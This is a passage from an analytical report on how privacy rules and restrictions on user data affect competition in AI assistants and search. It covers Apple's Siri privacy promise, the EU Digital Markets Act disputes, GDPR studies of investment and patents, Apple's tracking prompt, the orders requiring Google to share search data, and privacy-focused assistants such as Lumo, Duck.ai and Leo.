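Analysts see the promise as an advantage in trust. EMARKETER's *Siri’s privacy-first AI upgrade gives Apple a trust advantage* calls privacy central to the brand and contrasts Apple with companies like Meta and Google that depend more on advertising. The Next Web thinks an assistant that deletes conversations and doesn't train on them sets Apple apart, provided that it is good enough that people want to use it. The exclusion from training now applies only to people who decline the opt-in.

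It's much harder to show that this trust sells phones. iPhone revenue in the last three months of 2025 was a record $85 billion, 23% more than a year earlier, even though Apple still hadn't released the new Siri. This suggests that a weak assistant drove away few customers, but it doesn't show that the privacy promise attracted buyers, since people also buy iPhones for the camera, for the battery or because their family has them.

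The promise could still be a sensible choice if demand for a better assistant is weak. In the worked example of opt-in versus opt-out, if profit depends little on quality (ε = 0.02, with β = 0.1), training by default stops being the more profitable option once about 0.4% of customers leave because of it. A company that has advertised privacy for years could easily lose more than that. As more people choose phones partly for their assistants, ε will rise and the promise will become more expensive.

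Apple also kept its customers' requests from Google. Claims Journal's *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) reported concerns that relying on Google would undermine privacy. Google supplies technology and servers but receives no readable data, because the models run only on people's devices and in Private Cloud Compute, Apple's sealed-server system. Google can't use Siri conversations to improve Gemini, although they would show it what iPhone owners want from an assistant.

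It is less certain how much of this Apple owes to its promise. Google Cloud doesn't train on any business customer's prompts by default, so a company with no reputation for privacy could have obtained that term too. Apple got a technical barrier as well as the contractual one. Its size and its existing relationship with Google must have helped. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Apple's browser. The promise did give Apple a strong reason to insist, since a deal that exposed Siri requests to Google would have been very hard to explain to customers.

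### The dispute with the EU over rival assistants

In Europe, Apple also cites privacy in arguing over which other companies should have access to the iPhone. The Digital Markets Act requires it to give other developers free access to the same iPhone features its own services use. Apple may limit this access to protect the integrity of the phone, but the limits must be strictly necessary and proportionate, and Apple must justify them. If Siri can search someone's messages and operate their apps, the makers of ChatGPT or Gemini can ask for the same abilities.

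Apple first held back AI features over the EU's Digital Markets Act in June 2024. It said that Apple Intelligence would not come to the EU that year because opening up its systems could put users' privacy and security at risk. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, called this a "stunning" admission that Apple was using its AI to disable competition. Apple Intelligence reached iPhones in the EU at the end of March 2025, which suggests the obstacle could be overcome, though the features didn't yet include a Siri that could act across apps. The dispute now also covers Siri AI, which IT Brief Australia reported would not be available on some iPhones and iPads at first.

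Apple argues that its privacy promises bind only Apple. A rival assistant with Siri's access could send whole conversations to its maker's servers, keep them for years and train on them. The user might agree to this, but nobody would have asked the friends who wrote the messages. In December 2024 Apple complained that Meta had made 15 requests for access to Apple's technology, and warned that granting them all could let Meta read people's messages and emails. Meta answered that Apple brings up privacy whenever someone accuses it of anticompetitive behaviour.

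The case for opening the iPhone to rival assistants is that Apple decides what both Siri and its competitors may do. If only Siri can find the flight in a text message, another company's assistant will be less useful even if its model is better. People already give other companies access to their photos, contacts and location through permission screens, and EU privacy law would apply to a rival assistant just as it does to Siri. The European Commission is treating Google similarly. In January 2026 it began proceedings to specify how Google must give other AI services the same access to Android as Gemini has.

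Apple is right about the risk, especially to people who only wrote to an iPhone owner. But Apple now asks customers to let it train on conversations that may contain other people's messages, which weakens its argument for keeping rivals out altogether. It can't easily maintain that no permission screen would be good enough for OpenAI or Google.

Apple could instead let rival assistants see messages only if they process them on the phone or on sealed servers that the phone can check, as it already requires of Google's servers. That would protect users far better than a contract, and users could still choose a different model. But it would be expensive for small developers, and rivals would object if Apple set the technical standard. The Commission would then have to judge whether the condition is strictly necessary or just another way to favour Siri.

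## Who gains and who loses when user data is restricted?

A rule that restricts user data makes products worse, but it can still help a company if it hurts the company's rivals more. The two best-measured cases are the GDPR and the tracking prompt that Apple added to the iPhone in 2021. Both left many companies with less data and seem to have hurt small companies more than large ones. Regulators have also tried the opposite, ordering Google to give competitors data about its users' searches.

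### The data feedback loop

An AI product with more users collects more data, which can improve the product and attract still more users. Hagiu (2024) calls this data-enabled learning in *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*. If the loop is strong enough, a company with an early lead will pull further ahead until its rivals give up.

A small model shows how strong the loop has to be. Two companies sell the same kind of product at the same price, and each trains this year's version on data from last year's users. Let R be the leader's number of users divided by its rival's. By the power law error ∝ n^(−β), the rival's error is R^β times the leader's. Suppose people respond to this difference so that next year's ratio is

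R_next = (R^β)^k = R^(βk)

where k measures how readily people switch to a better product. The table follows a company that starts with nine times as many users as its rival.

| βk | Start | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.2 | 9 | 14 | 24 | 45 |

The lead grows only if βk is above 1. With β = 0.1, k would have to be above 10, so a product with 1% less error would have to attract over 10% more users than its rival. Few customers are that sensitive to error outside markets like coding tools. The model leaves out money, reputation and preinstalled apps, any of which can matter more than data.

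Economists disagree about how often such markets tip towards monopoly. *Competing with Big Data* (Prüfer and Schottmüller, 2021) models two companies that repeatedly decide how much to invest in innovation, with user data making quality cheaper to produce. In this model, the market tips "under very mild conditions". One reason for this more pessimistic result is that the companies choose their investments. A rival that has to pay more for each improvement has less reason to keep investing, and once it stops, the leader has little reason to improve either. A dominant company can also carry its advantage into a connected market, as a search engine might when it launches a chatbot.

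Hagiu and Wright (2023), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, distinguish learning across users from learning about one user. An assistant that learns from millions of corrections improves for everyone, including people who are still choosing a product. Learning how one person likes their emails written gives that person a reason to stay but doesn't attract anyone else. In their policy article *Data-enabled learning*, Hagiu and Wright argue that feedback loops based on data usually lock customers in less than ordinary network effects do, such as those of a messaging app that is useless unless a user's friends have it too.

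Their companion article, *Is knowledge power?*, discusses seven factors that determine whether the advantage lasts. The model above includes one of them, how quickly extra data stops helping. It also matters whether rivals can buy similar data or copy the resulting improvements, and whether old data stays useful. Expectations matter too, because people who think the leader will keep improving faster may choose its product even when it is no better today.

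A privacy rule that removes half of both companies' data leaves the ratio between them unchanged. Both products get worse, but the loop is no stronger or weaker than before. The rule changes the competition only if the companies lose different shares. Suppose 60% of the established company's users agree to share their data, but only 20% of the newcomer's do. The leader then has 3R times as much data, and

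R_next = (3R)^(βk)

With βk = 0.5, the lead would have faded without the rule, but under the rule it settles at three to one, because (3 × 3)^0.5 = 3. The consent rates are invented, but people seem more willing to share data with a company they already deal with. *Innovation and the GDPR*, a 2026 review of the economic evidence by Martin and von Grafenstein, describes a well-known company that asked its long-standing customers for consent again. The share who agreed to some collection rose from 57% to 72%, but only 3.5% agreed to let the company pass their data to other companies. A start-up with no customers of its own depends on that kind of sharing. Differential privacy adds to the imbalance, since a small company loses more accuracy for the same privacy guarantee.

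### What the GDPR did to data and investment

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) measured the GDPR's effect using a global cloud-computing provider's records on tens of thousands of companies from 2015 to 2021. It compared companies operating only in the EU with similar American ones in the same industries, before and after the law took effect in 2018. Two years later, the EU companies stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing than expected from the trend among the American companies.

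According to the February 2026 revision of the paper, companies reacted as if the law had made data 22% more expensive. The increase was 28% for software companies and 15% for manufacturers, and smaller for large companies than for small ones. Companies couldn't easily make up for less data by computing more, because they tend to need both together. But because most of them spend little on data compared with everything else, the researchers estimate that total production costs rose by only about 0.6% in software, 0.2% in services and 0.1% in manufacturing. Across the EU companies in these industries, that comes to €18.1 billion a year.

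Martin and von Grafenstein think the GDPR probably obstructs the use of data, but they reject this study as evidence. They point out that European companies' use of cloud services grew fast, though more slowly than in the United States, where investment in AI more than doubled between 2018 and 2020. The largest drop in storage was among manufacturers, who have less reason than software companies to hold personal data. The GDPR also covers computing with personal data as well as storing it, so a change in the balance between the two is a doubtful measure of what the law costs.

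These objections are serious, and the AI boom in particular could explain much of the gap. They leave the size of the GDPR's effect unknown, but they don't show that it was zero. Cloud storage is also a poor stand-in for training data because it holds everything from invoices to security footage.

The closest evidence on AI products comes from California, whose privacy law made it harder for companies to trade in personal data. Martin and von Grafenstein review a study of companies with voice-based AI products. Those that already had large stores of customer data gained more in customer satisfaction and financial performance after the law passed, and also invested more. The model predicts this pattern when a rule cuts off bought data but doesn't restrict a company's own data.

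American investors also became more cautious about Europe. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) compared deals from 2014 to 2019 in industries that depend heavily on data with deals in industries that don't, in both Europe and the United States. After the GDPR arrived, the number of financing rounds with American investors and no EU investors fell by 19.2% in Europe's data-heavy industries, relative to the rest. American investors also became less likely to lead a group of investors or to invest alone, so start-ups may have lost advice and contacts as well as money.

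Martin and von Grafenstein summarise earlier studies of venture investment, which found that the EU had roughly 22% to 25% fewer deals a month than expected from American trends, with larger effects on young companies. All of these figures are relative, which can exaggerate the harm. If an investor backed a less exposed start-up in Munich instead of a data-heavy one in Berlin, the comparison would show a loss in one group and a gain in the other, although Europe as a whole would have lost no deals.

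### AI patents before and after the GDPR

Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau (2025), in *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world*, report the largest effect on AI. They counted about 560,000 AI patents from the US patent office between 2000 and 2019, by inventors in 48 countries. From 2011, EU countries produced 10.8% fewer AI patents a year than expected based on other countries.

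The year 2011 is hard to defend as the start of the GDPR's effect. Yoon and colleagues chose it because EU officials set out their plans for reform that year, but the EU didn't adopt the law until 2016 and didn't apply it until 2018. Modern deep learning took off around 2012, led by American and Chinese companies, so Europe would probably have fallen behind on AI patents after 2011 under any privacy law. The researchers report that the effect also holds when they use 2016 or 2018 as the starting year, which answers part of this objection.

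Another limitation is that Yoon and colleagues left Japan, South Korea, Israel and a few other countries out of their sample because those countries' privacy laws are about as strict as the EU's. Some of them are strong in AI, so they could have shown whether strict privacy law and AI innovation can coexist. The researchers also report coefficients from their statistical model as percentages without converting them. The correct conversion changes 10.8% only slightly, to 10.2%, but elsewhere in the paper the same mistake gives an impossible fall of 103%.

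*Data-Biased Innovation* (Frey, Presidente and Andres, 2024), a study of 57 countries and 76 industries, found much smaller effects and a shift in the kind of AI being patented. It sorted AI patents from 2010 to 2021 by how much data their methods need. Deep learning counts as data-intensive, while data-saving methods include synthetic data, systems based on written rules, and transfer learning, which adapts a model trained for one task to another. After the GDPR, applicants with more business in the EU filed more data-saving patents and fewer data-intensive ones. VoxEU's *Redirecting AI* (2025), a summary of the research, adds that companies based in the EU drove the shift.

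Martin and von Grafenstein report that data-saving patents rose by 1.6%, data-intensive ones fell by 1.5%, and EU companies' AI patents fell by 1.1% overall. Frey and colleagues also found that established companies became more dominant. Synthetic data and transfer learning, both data-saving methods, later became standard ways to build AI products, including Apple's email summaries. But American companies still held a wide lead in data-saving patents, so the law didn't make data-saving AI a European specialty.

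Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a paper from the London School of Economics, concluded that EU regulation did not suppress innovation. They used 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office. For the GDPR, they compared patents in computer security and cryptography from before the law with those from 2019 to 2022:

| Growth in patents | EU | United States |
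|---|---|---|
| All security and cryptography patents | 22.6% | 47.4% |
| Patents with applicants or inventors in several countries | 70.9% | 44.2% |

Tomić and Dragičević treat the second row as a measure of quality and conclude that the law discouraged weak patents while good ones flourished. They also built an artificial comparison for the EU from American and Japanese data. The EU did worse than this comparison after the GDPR, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

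Their conclusion concerns different inventions from the studies of AI patents, so the two are compatible. A privacy law should increase demand for security and encryption, even if it makes training an AI model harder. They also counted AI patents, which grew faster in the EU than in the United States, but used them to test the effect of the AI Act proposed in 2021, with only one year of data after the proposal. They attribute only about 2% of the gap between European and American research spending to regulation, but the index behind that figure measures how countries regulate product markets in general, so it is weak evidence about privacy law.

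Patents and investment deals can't show whether restrictions on user data make AI products worse. Companies often keep their training methods secret instead of patenting them, and a patent count gives a trivial idea the same weight as a breakthrough. The number of deals doesn't show what the start-ups would have built. Almost all the data also ends by 2021 or 2022, before companies had hundreds of millions of chatbot conversations to train on.

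In a 2024 survey by the industry association Bitkom, 52% of the German companies surveyed said the GDPR obstructed their use of AI, up from 34% a year earlier. A separate survey by the research institute ZEW put the figure at 24%, up from 13% in 2020. Companies have an interest in complaining about regulation, and the gap between the surveys shows how much the answer depends on who asks and how. But both figures rose, and it makes sense that a law on personal data would matter more as companies tried to use more of it.

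Martin and von Grafenstein conclude that the GDPR has, on balance, significantly harmed innovation. The evidence that it did harm is stronger than the evidence that the harm was large, since most of the measured effects are small. In several studies, young, small and data-heavy companies suffered most. None of the studies of patents or investment measures the value of the privacy people gained, so they can't show whether the law's benefits outweighed its harms.

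### Apple's tracking prompt

In April 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Until then, most apps could read an identifier that let advertisers connect what someone did in one app with what they bought in another. With the new prompt, called App Tracking Transparency, an app gets the identifier only if the user taps "Allow". The prompt is about advertising, not AI training, but it shows what happens when a platform changes the default for data that many companies depend on.

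The analytics firm Flurry estimated that about 4% of daily users in the United States and 12% worldwide allowed tracking in the first weeks. Other firms reported rates several times higher, partly because they counted only people who had seen the prompt in a particular app.

In *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers*, Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues report an experiment covering more than 70,000 advertisers on Meta. They compared ads that Meta targeted using people's activity both on Meta and elsewhere with ads that it targeted using only their activity on Meta. The results indicate that without the outside data, the median advertiser's cost of winning a new customer would rise from about $44 to $60, an increase of 37%. Small advertisers lost more than large ones.

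Suppose a small online shop makes $50 from each new customer before advertising costs. If advertising costs $44 per new customer, the shop earns $6, but at $60 it loses $10 and has to stop advertising this way. A large brand can fall back on its own customer list, its shops or television. The experiment measured the loss of all outside data, whereas Apple's prompt affected only iPhones and iPads and still let advertisers use data from people who agreed to tracking, so the real increase in advertising costs was probably smaller. Meta, which campaigned against the prompt, employed one of the researchers.

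Meta expected to lose about $10 billion in revenue in 2022, roughly 8% of its 2021 revenue. Its revenue was almost flat in 2022 and then grew to $135 billion in 2023, after it invested heavily in AI that predicts people's interests from less data. Meta could do this because it still had data on everything people did on Facebook and Instagram. A small advertising network that had relied on other companies' data had no comparable data of its own.

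Apple also sells advertising, mainly in its App Store, and competitors accused it of using privacy to favour itself. The Financial Times reported in October 2021 that Apple's ads accounted for 58% of iPhone app downloads that came from ad clicks, up from 17% a year earlier. The figures came from the measurement firm Branch and may exaggerate the shift, because Apple's tracking prompt made it harder to trace downloads to other companies' ads.

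Apple replies that it holds itself to a stricter standard than other developers. Its apps don't show the tracking prompt because it defines tracking as combining data with other companies' data, which it says it doesn't do. It uses a separate, differently worded prompt to ask whether people want personalised ads from Apple. This definition of tracking is reasonable from the user's point of view, since someone who buys an app from Apple expects Apple to know about it. But it also benefits Apple, which rarely needs other companies' data because it owns the operating system and the App Store.

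France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million in March 2025 over its tracking prompt. It found that the way Apple had introduced the prompt was neither necessary nor proportionate, though it did not object to the prompt's aim. Apple's prompt didn't satisfy EU privacy law on its own, so an app had to ask for consent a second time, while a single refusal was enough to stop the tracking. The authority found that this hurt small publishers most, because they depend on data from other companies. Italy's authority fined Apple €98.6 million in December 2025 on similar grounds. Germany's authority had reached a preliminary view in February 2025 that Apple applied stricter rules to other companies than to itself.

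Apple disagreed with these decisions and warned in October 2025 that it might have to withdraw the prompt in Europe. It could resolve the regulators' complaint without doing so. Apple could keep the choice but let an app ask once, in words that satisfy both Apple and the law, and ask its own users the same question in the same form. That would remove the unfair part of the design, but small companies would still lose more than large ones whenever people refused.

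### Making Google share its search data

If data keeps rivals out, a regulator can order the leader to share it. An earlier version of Prüfer and Schottmüller's *Competing with Big Data* (2017) shows that competitors can avoid a tipped market by sharing information about users. In the model above, if both companies train on the same pooled data, the ratio of their errors is 1 regardless of company size, so the leader loses its data advantage. Prüfer's *Competition Policy and Data Sharing on Data-driven Markets* develops the idea into a legal proposal and compares it with alternatives such as breaking up dominant companies or taxing their use of data.

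In August 2024 an American judge, Amit Mehta, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025 he declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser but ordered it to give qualified competitors some of the data behind its search engine, including part of its web index and some records of what people searched for and how they responded to the results. Google is the first large company to face such an order. It has to apply privacy protections before it hands over the records, and a technical committee advises on those protections.

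Both sides have appealed. In July 2026 the US government and the states suing with it asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding and reverse the decision that lets Google keep sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). In October Google asked the court to overturn the finding (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). If Google wins, the legal basis for the data sharing disappears too. Both sides asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). They are still arguing in the lower court about how to carry out the order, and Google says the government and states want measures that go beyond it (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*).

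The EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google to offer rival search engines anonymised data on people's searches, clicks and views. In July 2026 the European Commission set binding rules for how Google must do this. The rules also cover AI chatbots that search the web, as Southern (2026) reports in *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals*, so OpenAI could receive data about Google's users. Including chatbots fits the way people now look things up, but it could give search data to a company that already has an enormous number of users.

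Google challenged this order in September at the EU's General Court, along with a second one that opens its Android phone software to other companies' AI (Telecompaper, *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*). It also asked the court to suspend both orders in the meantime, according to *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals*, a 2026 report in The News International. Google objects that it would have to share "people's private search history without sufficient anonymization" (quoted in Schwartz, *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data*, 2026). The headline of Euronews' report on the appeal (2026) includes a warning of "irreversible harm". Google profits from keeping the data to itself, but the warning has some basis, because a later court ruling can't easily undo the sharing once a competitor has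 copied the records or trained a model on them.

Taking names off search records doesn't make them anonymous. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with a number in place of each name. Reporters from the New York Times soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches about her town and her relatives. A company can avoid this problem by not linking one person's searches, but a single search can still contain someone's name and illness.

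The dataset Google first offered under the Digital Markets Act included only searches that at least 30 signed-in users had made over 13 months. DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine that promises not to track its users, complained that this left out about 99% of distinct search phrases. Both the complaint and Google's approach have some merit, because a threshold can exclude most phrases and still keep a large share of all searches. Suppose signed-in users make 100 million searches. Half are for one million common phrases, each typed by 50 people, and the other half are for phrases that only one person types. A threshold of 30 users removes 50 million of the 51 million phrases, or 98%, but only half of all searches.

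Rivals most need the missing half. Any search engine can learn from its own users what people want when they type "weather", but only a very large one sees enough rare searches to learn from them. Rare searches are also the most likely to identify somebody, so a lower threshold helps competition but harms privacy. Better technology can reduce this conflict but not remove it. For example, rivals could train their models on Google's records inside sealed servers, with noise added to protect individuals. That would be far safer than sending them the records, but the noise would hide many of the rare searches.

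Hagiu and Wright warn that mandatory data sharing can backfire and leave customers worse off. For example, a leader that has to give its data away might have less reason to collect it or to attract the users who produce it, while its rivals could rely on the shared data. Prüfer and Schottmüller would answer that once a market has tipped, the dominant company has little reason to innovate anyway. Search seems closer to their description, since Google has led it for more than two decades. Their argument is weaker for chatbots, where several large companies still compete hard.

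### Assistants sold on privacy

A few smaller companies offer assistants to people who don't want their conversations used for training. Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, launched Lumo in July 2025. DuckDuckGo offers Duck.ai, and Brave, which makes a browser that blocks trackers, offers Leo. None of the three trains models on users' chats. The table describes them as of 2025.

| | Proton's Lumo | DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai | Brave's Leo |
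|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Open-weight models, including Mistral's, on servers that Proton controls | Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral | Mostly open-weight models that Brave hosts, and some from Anthropic |
| Main protection | Keeps no logs and encrypts saved chats so that only the user can open them | Hides the user's network address from the model's supplier, which agrees not to train on chats | Hides the user's network address and doesn't keep chats on its servers |
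| The company's income | Subscriptions | Ads matched to the current search, and subscriptions | Ads, subscriptions, and search results sold to other developers |
| The company's size | Over 100 million accounts | About 3 billion searches a month | About 100 million monthly browser users |

The sizes are for each company as a whole, so they are a poor guide to how many people use its assistant. By comparison, ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and Google handles over 400 billion searches a month. Subscriptions suit the privacy-focused companies because they can't sell ads targeted using people's chats. But some people will pay for privacy only when the choice is clear, and the large chatbots are also free.

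The promises are also weaker than a sealed server's guarantee. Lumo has to decrypt a message to answer it, so users have to trust Proton not to copy it then. Duck.ai's suppliers receive the text of each chat, so hiding the user's network address doesn't keep them anonymous if the text contains their name. In November 2025 Brave began testing models that run in trusted execution environments, which would let users check part of its promise.

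Open-weight models, whose parameters are published so that anyone can run them, remove much of the disadvantage in general ability for companies with little user data to train on. Proton doesn't need a billion conversations to teach a model French or algebra, because it can use Mistral's models, which have already learned them. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. A small company can also adopt each new model as it appears instead of improving the previous one itself.

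As with Apple's use of Gemini, people who use Leo or Lumo may benefit from data that other companies' users contributed, while their own chats stay out of training. This works only while other developers collect the data and release the models trained on it. If they stopped releasing their best models, small companies would have to license closed ones, as DuckDuckGo does, and accept the supplier's price and terms.

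Open weights don't show a company where its product fails, so Proton, like Apple with its sealed servers, has to rely on its own tests and on users who report faults. Relying on these may not make a small assistant much worse today, given the modest gains in the experiments with chat logs, but it does slow the assistant's improvement at whatever its own customers do differently from everyone else.

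Search is the larger gap, because an assistant that answers questions about current events needs an index of the web and a way to tell which pages are useful, and a published language model contains neither. DuckDuckGo gets many of its results from Microsoft's Bing, and it was among the companies that pushed for access to Google's search data. That data would let it improve a private service with the records of people who chose Google instead, which is defensible only if the anonymisation works.

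Brave built its own index instead, partly with data from volunteers. People who join its Web Discovery Project let the browser report some of their searches and the pages they visit. The system is designed to reveal a page to Brave only after enough people have independently reported it. The project shows that a privacy-first company can have its own feedback loop, but Brave has to persuade people to take part, and its threshold hides rare pages, just as Google's hides rare searches.
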